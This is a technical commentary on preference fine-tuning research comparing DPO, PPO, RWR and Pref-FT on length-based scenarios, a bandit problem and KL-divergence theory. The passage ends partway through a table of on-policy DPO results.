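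Taken literally, the coverage measure would give the wrong answer for Skew Length. A language model's probability for a response is a product of one factor per token, so shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. If a typical token has a probability of one half, removing 173 tokens multiplies the probability by $2^{173}$, or about $10^{52}$. Even if the model has only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at that point, the truncated response is far more probable than the full one. But the reference policy seldom writes short responses, because there are far more long texts than short ones and their small probabilities add up. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this problem in their plots by comparing distributions of length, and the overlap in the table makes sense only as overlap between length distributions.

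The empty cell would combine a reward that peaks near the reference policy's usual output with data that lies elsewhere. An experimenter could fill it by truncating responses as in Skew Length and then preferring the one whose length is closer to 203. In the example pair, A with 120 words would beat B with 30. Nearly all responses would be shorter than 203, so the longer one would usually win. A reward model might learn to always favor longer responses, because the data would contain few that were too long.

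The empty cell would be a useful test because the reference policy would already be close to the best length, and training could make it worse. Of the other three scenarios, Mode Length requires little change to the policy, and the other two reward an algorithm for changing it quickly. In the empty cell, a cautious algorithm might do better than a fast one that relies on the flawed reward model. A generation limit would hide some of the damage. If 203 is in tokens and the limit is 256, a response can overshoot by at most 53 tokens.

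### Three changes at once

Tajwar and colleagues use Skew Length to test whether their findings hold when coverage is poor. The way the dataset is built suggests that comparing it with Min Length cannot isolate the effect of coverage, because truncation also changes two other things.

The change is meant to make the data unlike the reference policy's responses. With $m = 50$ and original lengths of 203 words, only about 10% of the responses in Skew Length are longer than 150 words, and fewer than 1 pair in 100 compares two such responses. A reward model therefore gets little direct evidence about differences among long responses, which the policy writes at the start of training. This gap may do little harm when the rule is to prefer fewer words, because a model that has learned the rule from short responses only has to apply it to longer ones.

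Truncation also moves the data closer to the optimum. Tajwar and colleagues note that the Skew Length data cover the reward's peak. This makes the task easier for algorithms that learn directly from the responses in the dataset. Under the same assumptions, the preferred responses in Skew Length average about 28 words, so a model that imitated them would write responses of roughly that length. In Min Length, the preferred responses are only somewhat shorter than usual. If the original lengths were normally distributed with a mean of 203 words and a standard deviation of 60, the shorter response in each pair would average about 169 words.

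Pref-FT could therefore finish with much shorter responses in Skew Length than in Min Length without any improvement in the algorithm, which would make poor coverage look helpful. For this reason, it is safer to compare algorithms within Skew Length than to compare one algorithm's final length across the two scenarios.

The remaining change is that short preferred responses in Skew Length usually end abruptly because they are the beginnings of longer answers, whereas those in Min Length are usually complete. A policy could succeed in Min Length by learning to answer briefly, but in Skew Length it may learn to stop where the reference policy almost never would. Both behaviors earn a high gold reward because the rule only measures length.

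A reward model could also learn to reward broken endings instead of short responses, but this risk is probably minor. If the procedure selects responses independently, the ending distinguishes the two responses only in the 9.5% of pairs where the procedure selected exactly one. A reward model that relied on endings in those pairs and guessed on the rest would get about 55% of labels right, compared with 100% for one that relied on length. The broken endings are more likely to affect what the policy learns to write than how accurate the reward model is.

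Other datasets could separate the three changes. The table compares the two existing scenarios with three hypothetical ones.

| Dataset | Weak overlap with the reference policy | Data closer to the optimum | Abrupt endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | no | no | no |
| Skew Length | yes | yes | yes |
| Complete responses that are naturally short; shorter wins | yes | yes | no |
| Complete responses that are unusually long; shorter wins | yes | no, further away | no |
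| Truncated responses; closest to 203 wins | yes | no, further away | yes |

Comparing Skew Length with a dataset of naturally short responses would show the effect of the abrupt endings, if the two datasets had the same distribution of lengths. An experimenter could produce naturally short responses by asking the reference policy for brief answers and then removing that request from the prompt.

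The dataset of unusually long responses would be the hardest test of coverage. Its pairs would still favor shorter responses, but none would contain a response near the optimum. An algorithm that imitates preferred responses would at first learn to write longer responses than the reference policy does. To succeed, an algorithm would have to extend the preference for shorter responses to lengths well below those in the data. Skew Length does not require this, because its data include very short responses.

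## What a simplified model and theory predict

Results on the length datasets depend on the reward model and the truncation procedure as well as the training algorithm. Tajwar and colleagues therefore also compared the algorithms on a much smaller problem with no reward model or natural language. They offer a theory of why some algorithms reach rare, high-reward responses sooner.

### A bandit problem with a rare or a common target

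In a bandit problem, a learner takes an action, receives a reward and starts over. Here the prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the action is a response of exactly 10 tokens. The response's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards.

To build the reference policy, Tajwar and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, with location −0.7 and scale 0.4. They clipped the samples to the interval from −1 to 1, divided it into 100 equal bins and numbered them 0 to 99. Each bin stands for a token, and the token's probability is the bin's share of the samples. They then defined two rewards for a token $a$:

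$$R_1(a) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2\right), \qquad R_2(a) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-20}{10}\right)^2\right)$$

Each reward has a maximum of 1 and falls to about 0.37 ten tokens from its peak. The Cauchy curve peaks near token 15, so $R_2$ is high for tokens that the reference policy often produces. Token 20 has a probability of about 1.5% and token 70 about 0.2%. Both probabilities would be about 1.6 times as high if "clipped" means that samples outside the interval were dropped. Reference responses score roughly 0.03 to 0.05 on average under $R_1$ and 0.24 to 0.38 under $R_2$, depending on what "clipped" means.

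$R_1$ corresponds to Min Length, where the best responses are rare, and $R_2$ corresponds to Mode Length. Skew Length has no counterpart because the algorithms receive the true reward, so poor data cannot make a reward model inaccurate.

The analogy with Min Length is loose because cutting a few words from any response improves it in Min Length, but under $R_1$ a token near 15 and its neighbours all score almost exactly zero. Most of the useful signal comes from responses that contain a token near 70. At least a third of reference responses contain a token between 60 and 80, so the peak is uncommon but reachable.

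### What the bandit runs found

Tajwar and colleagues trained a small transformer with 0.9 million parameters. They drew ten responses per prompt, tuned the learning rate for each experiment, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, IPO learned a better policy than best-of-N or RWR, though its lead over RWR was smaller under $R_2$. IPO differs from best-of-N in several ways, so a more informative comparison adds just one term to best-of-N, which lowers the probability of the nine responses other than the best. This negative gradient improved best-of-N under both rewards and closed the gap to IPO. But a negative gradient doesn't always help. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO under $R_2$.

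For the same total amount of data, on-policy best-of-N also learned faster when it drew fresh samples often in small batches than when it drew large batches rarely. The difference was much smaller under $R_2$. Taking more gradient steps on each batch generally slowed RWR, though five steps worked better than two, and ten better than seven.

The final rewards on the rare-peak problem, $R_1$, were as follows.

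| Algorithm | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient | Final reward | Hours to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO | no | yes | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| On-policy RWR | yes | no | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| On-policy IPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 0.12 |

If every token missed 70 by the same distance, a reward of 0.82 would correspond to a miss of about 4.5 tokens, and 0.92 to about 2.9. Within IPO, fresh samples raise the reward from 0.82 to 0.92. On-policy IPO ties with PPO on reward, so its advantage here is speed.

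Fresh samples probably help more in the bandit than in preference fine-tuning, because the bandit's on-policy algorithms score each new response with the true reward instead of a learned proxy. This gives them information that offline IPO never receives.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The theory treats training as moving a policy $p$ towards a target distribution $q$, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. There are two ways to measure the remaining distance:

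$$\text{forward: } D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Forward KL is an average over the target, so it is large when the policy $p$ gives little probability to something the target often produces. Reverse KL is an average over the policy, so it is large when the policy often produces something the target rarely does. As Lambert explains, minimizing forward KL therefore tends to spread probability over all the target's modes, or peaks (mode-covering), while minimizing reverse KL can concentrate it on one peak and leave out the others (mode-seeking).

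Both divergences are zero only when $p = q$, so minimizing either one produces the same policy if the policy can represent the target and training runs to completion. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the gradients of the two divergences also agree to first order when the distributions are close. The choice of divergence therefore matters mainly when the policy starts far from the target or cannot represent it.

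Tajwar and colleagues focus on the first situation. They argue that reverse KL moves probability faster even when the policy can match the target, which matters because developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting.

### Which algorithms count as mode-seeking

Three lemmas connect the algorithms to these divergences.

**Lemma 6.1** covers on-policy methods: on-policy reinforcement learning and on-policy weighted supervised training both minimise a regularised reverse KL to the optimal policy. The proof starts from the same formula for the reward as DPO, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $Z$ is the normalising constant. Substituting this into the training loss gives

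$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r] + \beta D(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta D(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*) - \beta\log Z$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy being trained, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the reverse KL. The result is exact for reinforcement learning with this penalty, but $\pi^*$ is optimal for whatever reward the algorithm uses, so training with a proxy reward moves the policy towards the proxy's optimum.

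The lemma is less convincing for on-policy RWR. Its proof assumes that RWR has the same loss, but the RWR loss that Tajwar and colleagues give for the bandit has no KL penalty. The first gradient step on this loss with a fresh batch raises the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ instead.

Sampling and divergence can also be chosen separately. Zucchet and Linderman varied the two independently in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher. The lower entropy (less varied output) usually seen with on-policy distillation came from using reverse KL on each token, not from on-policy sampling.

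**Lemma 6.2** covers contrastive methods such as DPO and IPO. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[c_1 g_w - c_2 g_l\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ are not negative. Supervised training sets $c_2 = 0$. The lemma has two parts:

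- For any model at any step, there is some dataset on which a positive $c_2$ widens the gap between the two log-probabilities at least as much as $c_2 = 0$ does.
- If the average of $g_w \cdot g_l$ is also zero or negative throughout training, the preferred response ends up at least as probable, and the dispreferred one at most as probable, as with $c_2 = 0$.

For a single pair and a small step, the negative term adds $\eta c_2(\|g_l\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l)$ to the gap. If $y_l is drawn from the model, $g_l$ averages to zero, so $g_w\cdot g_l$ does too, and the average change in the gap cannot be negative. At least one choice of $y_l$ must therefore help. The negative term also adds $-\eta c_2\, g_w\cdot g_l$ to the preferred response's log-probability, which explains the condition in the second part.

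The first part guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists, not that a particular set of pairs will work. The second part can fail in a simple case. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable logit (a score before conversion to a probability) for each of three response lengths, and it produces short responses 5% of the time, medium ones 65% and long ones 30%. The dot product then equals the sum of squared probabilities, 0.515, minus the combined probability of the two responses in the pair.

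- For short over medium, it is $0.515 - 0.70 = -0.185$, so the condition holds.
- For short over long, it is $0.515 - 0.35 = 0.165$, so the condition fails. The negative gradient still widens the gap between short and long, but short responses gain less than they would from supervised training, because much of the probability removed from long responses goes to medium ones.

Tajwar and colleagues observed a stronger version of this in the bandit. With few prompts, IPO raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of dispreferred ones. With more prompts, both probabilities fell, and responses outside the dataset became more likely.

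**Lemma 6.3** covers offline supervised methods, which maximise log-probability with a weight $F(x,y)$ on each response. The weights must be nonnegative, with at least one positive weight per prompt. Reweighting the reference probabilities gives a new distribution, $\tilde\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}F/Z$, where $Z$ is now the normalising constant for this product. The loss for each prompt equals $Z$ times the forward KL divergence $D(\tilde\pi\|\pi_\theta)$, plus a constant.

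The lemma allows methods to have different targets. With $F = \exp(r/\beta)$, as in offline RWR, $\tilde\pi$ is the optimal policy that reinforcement learning aims for. Pref-FT has a different target because it imitates the winning response in each pair. If the policy above supplies both responses and the shorter wins, a short response wins whenever at least one of the two is short, which happens in $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of pairs. A perfectly trained Pref-FT model would therefore write short responses only about 10% of the time. DPO has no such limit when the labels are noiseless. This difference alone could let DPO beat Pref-FT in Min Length, even if mode-seeking had no effect on speed.

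### The theorem about speed

Theorem 6.5 compares one gradient step on each divergence, from the same policy and with the same learning rate. It assumes a finite set of categories with an independent logit for each. Apart from a shared constant, the steps change the log-probability of category $x$ by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,[q(x)-p(x)], \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p(x)\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + D(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

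The theorem is about how far each step shifts probability between two categories, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In each case it holds for suitable constants, which determine how large the margins must be.

| Case | Current probabilities | Target probabilities | Effect of reverse KL compared with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal, and not too close to 0 or 1 | $x_1$ higher by a fixed margin | raises $x_1$ more relative to $x_2$ |
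| 2 | $x_1$ higher by a fixed margin, but not close to 1 | equal, and well above the current probability of $x_1$ | favours $x_1$, which is already more likely |
| 3 | same as case 2 | equal, and well below the current probability of $x_2$ | cuts $x_1$ more relative to $x_2$ |

In case 1, let $p$ be the shared current probability and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the targets. The forward step shifts the log-odds by $\eta(q_1 - q_2)$, and the reverse step shifts them by $\eta p(\log q_1 - \log q_2)$. The reverse step therefore depends on the ratio of the targets, while the forward step depends only on their difference.

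Case 2 follows from the factor $p(x)$. Suppose two categories each have a target of 45%, but the policy currently gives them 20% and 2%, with the remaining 78% on a category whose target is 10%. Reverse KL raises the two logits by $0.44\eta$ and $0.09\eta$, while forward KL raises them by $0.25\eta$ and $0.43\eta$. Reverse KL's smaller increase for the rarer category, despite the equal targets, is an example of mode-seeking.

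Case 3 also depends on the factor $p$. When the target is far below both current probabilities, $\log(q/p)$ is strongly negative, and multiplying it by $p$ makes the reduction larger for the more common category.

### Short, medium and long responses

The same formulas can show how each divergence behaves when the target favors responses that the policy rarely produces. For the policy with 5% short, 65% medium and 30% long responses, and a target of 90%, 8% and 2%, the reverse KL is about 2.03. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative gradient entry means the logit rises.

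| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Target probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL gradient | −0.85 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Reverse KL gradient | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Probability after one forward step, $\eta = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Probability after one reverse step, $\eta = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Forward KL more than triples the share of short responses, while reverse KL raises it only from 5% to about 7%. Reverse KL also makes medium responses slightly more common, although their target share is far lower. Their logit hardly falls, so they gain some of the probability that long responses lose.

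A larger learning rate would not remove the difference. Multiplying the reverse step by about 3.5 would match the forward push on short responses, but medium responses would still fall behind short ones by much less than under the forward step.

This example doesn't contradict Theorem 6.5, because it falls under none of the theorem's three cases. But it shows that reverse KL is not always the faster way to reach a rare target.

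### Can a rare target meet the conditions?

The condition in case 1 that the current probability must not be too close to zero is stricter than it looks. From the two expressions above, reverse KL is faster only if

$$p > \frac{q_1 - q_2}{\log q_1 - \log q_2}$$

For targets of 90% and 2%, the right-hand side is about 0.23. Two categories at 30% each satisfy the condition, but two at 5% each do not.

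In the three-category example, too, reverse KL is slowest when the target is rare and catches up only once the target is fairly common. Once the policy reaches 30% short, 60% medium and 10% long, reverse KL pushes short responses up slightly faster than forward KL (0.64 compared with 0.60). If short responses instead start at 0.1%, with the rest divided as before, the reverse push is only about 0.009, compared with 0.90 for forward KL.

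More extreme targets lower the threshold, because the logarithm in the denominator grows. Suppose training starts at the reference policy with two equally likely responses. Then $\log q_1 - \log q_2 = (r_1 - r_2)/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes reverse KL faster at a fixed learning rate. By Lemma 6.1, however, the reinforcement-learning loss is $\beta$ times the reverse KL, so its first update changes the log-odds by $\eta p(r_1 - r_2)$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Comparing the two divergences at the same learning rate is therefore a poor guide to the speed of real algorithms, especially as Tajwar and colleagues tuned learning rates separately.

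Sampling is another obstacle, because the theorem uses exact gradients, while an on-policy algorithm learns only from the responses it samples. If a category made up 0.1% of responses, a batch of 64 would include at least one example only about 6% of the time. *SAGE* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where training with a reverse-KL penalty concentrates probability on responses the reference policy already favors, at the expense of rarer lines of reasoning.

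Forward KL is also difficult to minimize when the reference policy rarely produces the responses that the target favors. An offline algorithm cannot sample from the target, so it has to reweight responses from the reference policy. In the three-category example, each short response needs a weight of $0.90/0.05 = 18$, and if the dataset contains no short responses, the algorithm has none to reweight.

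Evidence from another task also suggests that neither divergence is always better. Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, trained models to withhold particular facts by imitating a teacher model. Both divergences worked well when the teacher gave strong corrections throughout a response. When its corrections were weak or faded after the first few tokens, forward KL did better.

A concentrated policy isn't by itself evidence of mode-seeking. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward, the reference model and the penalty together determine the target, and that a weak penalty tends to produce a concentrated target with either divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a language model can learn to produce one valid answer much more easily than it can learn to match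 a whole distribution of valid answers. Min Length doesn't penalise collapse to a single response, because its best policy always gives the same empty response.

The theorem therefore gives little support for the idea that on-policy algorithms win on rare targets because reverse KL is faster. They did win in the bandit's rare-peak problem, but a likelier explanation is that they reached the peak in stages. A token at 60 already has a reward of 0.37 under $R_1$, so an algorithm can make such tokens more common and then draw new responses that land closer to 70. In Min Length, the progression can be even more gradual. A policy that usually writes 200 words can first shift toward responses of 170, which it already produces fairly often, and then sample from a distribution in which 140 words is no longer unusual. The three-category calculation leaves out these intermediate steps because it treats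 short responses as a single, distant category.

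## What training runs on the length scenarios found

In the bandit problem, algorithms that drew fresh samples did better on a rare target, but they also saw the true reward. Tajwar and colleagues ran similar comparisons on the length scenarios, where the algorithms learn the reward from preference pairs and the policy is a language model. They presented these early results at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, and used a small model with 1.4 billion parameters.

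### The training procedure

The policy is Pythia-1.4B, with the smaller Pythia reward model and the 256-token generation limit described earlier.

An on-policy algorithm generates a batch of $B$ responses, scores them with the reward model and splits them into minibatches of 64. It takes one gradient step on each minibatch, then discards the batch and generates another. Every step uses 64 new responses whatever the value of $B$, so two runs with different batch sizes have used about the same amount of data after the same number of steps.

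The difference is how old the responses are when the policy trains on them. With a batch of 256, the policy has already been updated three times before training reaches the last minibatch.

| Batch size $B$ | Gradient steps per batch | Age of the oldest responses, in updates | Average age, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 192 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 256 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

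Stale responses, which come from an earlier version of the policy, can move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose a policy averages 200 words when it generates a batch and 180 by the time training reaches the last minibatch. REINFORCE makes a 190-word response more likely because it was shorter than the batch average, even though it is now longer than the policy's current average.

Even the largest batch is only three updates out of date, so the batch-size runs compare fresh data with slightly stale data. This makes them weak evidence about offline training, where the dataset never changes.

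The searches for good settings also differed in size. Tajwar and colleagues list 20 combinations of learning rate and KL weight for DPO, 20 combinations of learning rate and temperature for RWR, five learning rates for PPO, and four for Pref-FT. If each published run is the best from its search, the DPO run was chosen from four times as many settings as the PPO run.

### Fresh samples helped when the target was rare

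In the Min Length scenario, PPO with smaller batches produced shorter responses. The proxy reward also rose faster with batches of 64 and 128 than with 192 and 256. Tajwar and colleagues found the same trend for RWR and REINFORCE, apart from some unstable runs.

In Skew Length, smaller batches again gave higher gold rewards. The gaps in proxy reward between batch sizes were much larger than in Min Length.

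In Mode Length, batch size made little difference to PPO's proxy or gold reward. The other algorithms also performed about equally well at every batch size, although some runs with fresher samples were unstable. The reference policy already writes responses near the target of 203, so no algorithm has much room to improve.

For RWR and REINFORCE, the summary plots show the gold reward averaged over all of training. An algorithm that starts producing short responses sooner scores higher on this measure, even if a slower one eventually catches up. The plots are therefore better evidence that fresh samples speed up training than that they improve the final policy.

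In Min Length and Skew Length, sampling evidently can help even though it adds no new labels, probably because the reward model only has to learn that shorter is better. It can apply that rule to responses much shorter than most in its training data. A reward model for helpfulness is harder to learn, since the features that separate good answers from bad ones may change as the policy improves.

### Reusing samples

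An algorithm can take several gradient steps on the same batch of responses instead of discarding it after one pass. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with PPO and on-policy best-of-N in the Min Length and Skew Length scenarios.

In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight steps per sample as with one. Best-of-N did better with two steps than with one, but got worse with heavy reuse. In Skew Length, two or four steps worked better than one, while eight made PPO unstable.

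Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reused samples to clipping, which removes a response from the update once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. Best-of-N has no such limit. If response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 203 words and a standard deviation of 60, the shortest of four samples averages about 141 words. Training on these winners moves the policy towards 141, and a new batch would contain even shorter responses. Continuing to train on the old batch instead pulls the policy back towards 141.

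In Min Length, a batch of 256 with one step per sample slowed PPO down. A batch of 64 with eight steps per sample did not, even though its oldest responses were seven updates out of date, compared with three for the larger batch. PPO uses clipping in both cases, so clipping does not explain the difference.

Reuse may waste fewer responses, which could explain the discrepancy. Every reused response contributes to at least one update while it is fresh, so little is lost if clipping later removes it. In a single pass over a large batch, clipping may remove a response before it contributes to any update. The discrepancy could also come from random variation between runs.

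### DPO compared with supervised training

To study the negative gradient, Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO, which lowers the probability of dispreferred responses, with two other offline algorithms that do not, Pref-FT and offline RWR. DPO produced much shorter responses than the other two in Min Length and Skew Length. All three performed about equally well in Mode Length.

A simple model shows why DPO can get so much further. Suppose the policy stops with the same probability $h$ before every token. Ignoring which tokens it writes, a response of $\ell$ tokens has probability $P(\ell) = (1-h)^{\ell}h$, and the average length is $(1-h)/h$. For a preferred response of length $\ell_w$ and a longer dispreferred one of length $\ell_l$,

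$$\log P(\ell_w) - \log P(\ell_l) = (\ell_l - \ell_w)\,\log\frac{1}{1-h}$$

This gap grows with $h$ for every pair in which the shorter response is preferred. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling until the policy ends its responses immediately, even if every response in the dataset is longer than 100 tokens.

Pref-FT maximises the average of $\log P(\ell_w)$ instead. The best value of $h$ makes the average length of the policy's responses equal to that of the preferred responses, which was about 169 words in the earlier illustration of Min Length. Offline RWR ends at a weighted average of the lengths in the dataset, so it cannot go below the shortest one.

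At the lowest temperature in the search, 0.1, RWR trains almost entirely on the highest-scoring responses. At a temperature of 10, a response one standard deviation above average gets about 1.1 times the weight of an average one, so RWR is close to plain imitation of the dataset.

A real language model won't follow this simpler model exactly, because it can learn to stop at some points and not others. Still, DPO's final length of 1.0 in Min Length is close to the simpler model's prediction. This suggests that DPO did better mainly because its loss has a more extreme optimum, and less because of the faster, mode-seeking updates that Tajwar and colleagues emphasise.

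### DPO on fresh pairs

DPO normally trains on a fixed dataset, but it can also use fresh samples. In the on-policy version that Tajwar and colleagues tested, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the algorithm applies the DPO loss to pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses. This version combines on-policy sampling with a negative gradient.

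Tajwar and colleagues report that on-policy DPO converged faster and to a better solution than offline DPO, PPO and on-policy RWR in Min Length and Skew Length. In Mode Length, all the algorithms again performed about equally. They suggest that contrasting two responses gives a stronger and less noisy signal than PPO gets from the same batch, but caution that on-policy DPO may not always beat PPO.

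Under the simple stopping model, fresh pairs might be faster because DPO gives less weight to a pair as the gap between its implicit rewards grows. If the policy's average length has fallen from 203 tokens to 4 and $\beta = 0.5$, the highest value in the search, an original pair whose lengths differ by 90 tokens has a weight of about 0.00005 and hardly affects training. A fresh pair whose lengths differ by 5 tokens has a weight of about 0.37. With $\beta = 0.05$, however, the original pair would still have a weight of 0.27, so the benefit depends on $\beta$.

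On-policy DPO may have another advantage here, because it uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while PPO and RWR also depend on the gaps between them. The length labels do not determine the size of those gaps, so PPO may gain little from shortening a response that is already short. On-policy DPO would still treat the shorter response as clearly better.

### Final lengths and training times

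Tajwar and colleagues report the average final length and the hours to convergence for four algorithms. Lower lengths are better in both scenarios.

| Algorithm | Min Length: final length | Min Length: hours | Skew Length: final length | Skew Length: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.3 | 11.8 (14.0) | 0.12 |
| PPO | 20.5 (25.4) | 4.84 | 15.8 (11.1) | 7.26 |
| On-policy RWR | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.5 | 15.8 (9.3) | 15.5 |
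| On-policy DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.4 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.4 |

Offline DPO has a lower average than PPO in both scenarios, even though it never samples from the policy. When Tajwar and colleagues varied how old the samples were within one algorithm, fresher samples helped, but they did not make every on-policy algorithm better than every offline one. In Min Length, on-policy DPO reached the same final length as offline DPO in less time. It reached a shorter length only in Skew Length, where offline DPO stopped improving after about seven minutes.

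It is hard to tell how many of these differences would appear again if the experiment were repeated. Tajwar and colleagues used five random seeds for the bandit runs, but they don't say how many they used for the language-model runs or what the values in brackets mean. If the brackets are standard deviations across five runs, the difference between offline DPO and PPO is 4.0 in Skew Length, with a standard error of about 8, and 19.5 in Min Length, with a standard error of about 11. Neither difference would be convincing alone. If the brackets instead describe the spread of responses within a single run, they don't show how much a new run might differ.

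In Min Length, PPO's spread in response length is larger than its average. Since lengths cannot be negative, the underlying values must include many short ones and a few much longer ones. Depending on what the bracketed figures measure, either PPO occasionally wrote long responses or some of its runs largely failed.

The penalty for diverging from the reference policy may also have kept PPO from shortening its responses further. A policy that always gives an empty response has a KL divergence of $-\ln p_0$ from the reference policy, where $p_0$ is the reference policy's probability of giving an empty response. If $p_0$ is one in a million, the divergence is 13.8. The penalty is then about 2.8 reward points at PPO's initial KL weight of 0.2, which PPO adjusts during training, but only 0.14 points at DPO's lowest weight of 0.01. The algorithms' objectives may therefore have favored different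 lengths.

Algorithms that shorten responses quickly have an advantage in training time. Generating 64 responses of 5 tokens takes much less computation than generating 64 of 200, so an early fall in length makes every later round faster. This would not happen in a task where good answers have a normal length, so on-policy DPO's twelvefold speed advantage over PPO in Min Length may be much smaller in other tasks.

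Policies that write nothing or almost nothing get the best scores in the table. PPO's 20-word answers score worse, but a user would probably find them more useful.

### AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback

Tajwar and colleagues also tested their findings on preferences that are not about length. For AlpacaFarm, they again used Pythia-1.4B, with a learned model of human preferences as the gold reward. Larger batches, which made the samples staler, lowered the gold reward for both on-policy RWR and REINFORCE. Among the offline algorithms, DPO improved on the reference policy more than Pref-FT did.

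The UltraFeedback runs started from Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, after supervised training on GPT-3.5 responses. The preference pairs contained responses from stronger and more varied models, including GPT-4. The gold reward was UltraRM, a reward model built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. DPO again improved much more than Pref-FT. These runs compared only offline algorithms, so the evidence for using fresh samples outside the length scenarios comes from AlpacaFarm and the small Pythia model.

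Neither experiment controlled for length. This is a significant gap because Park and colleagues found that DPO can roughly double the length of a model's answers. If the gold reward models give longer responses higher scores, DPO's lead over Pref-FT may come partly from its longer answers. DPO's lead in Min Length, by contrast, could only come from doing better at the stated goal.

### When preferred responses become less likely

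In the bandit problem, IPO made preferred responses less likely when there were many prompts. DPO can do the same, because its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, and that gap can grow even as both become less likely, if the dispreferred one falls further.

Tajwar and colleagues tracked both probabilities on held-out pairs. They found opposite trends for preferred responses under DPO.

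| Experiment | Algorithm | Preferred responses | Dispreferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | DPO | less likely | less likely |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | Pref-FT | more likely | more likely |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | DPO | more likely | less likely |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | Pref-FT | more likely | more likely |

DPO produced a larger gap than Pref-FT in both experiments. Pref-FT trains only on preferred responses, but it also made the dispreferred ones more likely, presumably because the two are similar.

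Tajwar and colleagues think DPO's two trends differ because the paired responses in UltraFeedback are less alike. A pair might contain one answer from GPT-4 and another from GPT-3.5, so a large enough model can raise the probability of one without raising that of the other. But the model, the data and the reference policy all changed between the experiments, so the results cannot show which change was responsible.

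The source of the responses may explain part of the difference. Suppose the reference policy writes both responses in every pair. Averaged over pairs, and with $\rho$ again standing for a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\rho_w + \log\rho_l\big] = -2\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big] \le 0$$

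The average log-probability of preferred responses can therefore rise only if that of dispreferred responses falls by at least as much. This limit does not apply to UltraFeedback, because models other than the reference policy wrote its responses. The Mistral reference policy had learned from GPT-3.5's answers, so training could still make GPT-4's answers much more likely.

The AlpacaFarm results do not quite fit this account. Pref-FT raised both probabilities there, which should not happen on average if the held-out responses are plain samples from the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues describe generating the responses with Pythia-1.4B, but the dataset they released is named "Relabelled AlpacaFarm", so it may contain responses from another source. The plotted responses may also differ from plain samples for another reason, such as the generation limit.

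In Min Length, the probability of preferred responses has to fall for training to succeed, so a fall is not necessarily a bad sign. Suppose training cuts the policy's average response length in the simple stopping model from 203 tokens to 1. The log-probability of a 120-token preferred response then falls by about 78, and that of a 210-token dispreferred response by about 140, because both are much longer than the responses the policy now writes.

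When DPO is trained on human preferences and lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, that probability may shift to a worse response. Tajwar and colleagues note that DPO can extrapolate to good or bad responses outside the dataset. In a length scenario, anyone can tell which has happened by counting words.

### Is on-policy data always better for DPO?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how widely the advice to use fresh samples applies in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, published at ICLR 2026. They trained five models for two rounds of DPO. In each round, a model learned either from static pairs, which used the responses already in UltraFeedback, or from on-policy pairs, whose responses the model wrote itself. PairRM, a separate preference model, labelled both kinds of pairs, so any difference in results comes from the responses rather than the labeller.

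The outcome measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. A judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, and the win rate is adjusted for differences in length. The table gives the results after one round. The last column is the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the starting model's own responses to UltraFeedback's.

| Model | Win rate before training | After static pairs | After on-policy pairs | Own responses preferred |
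|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
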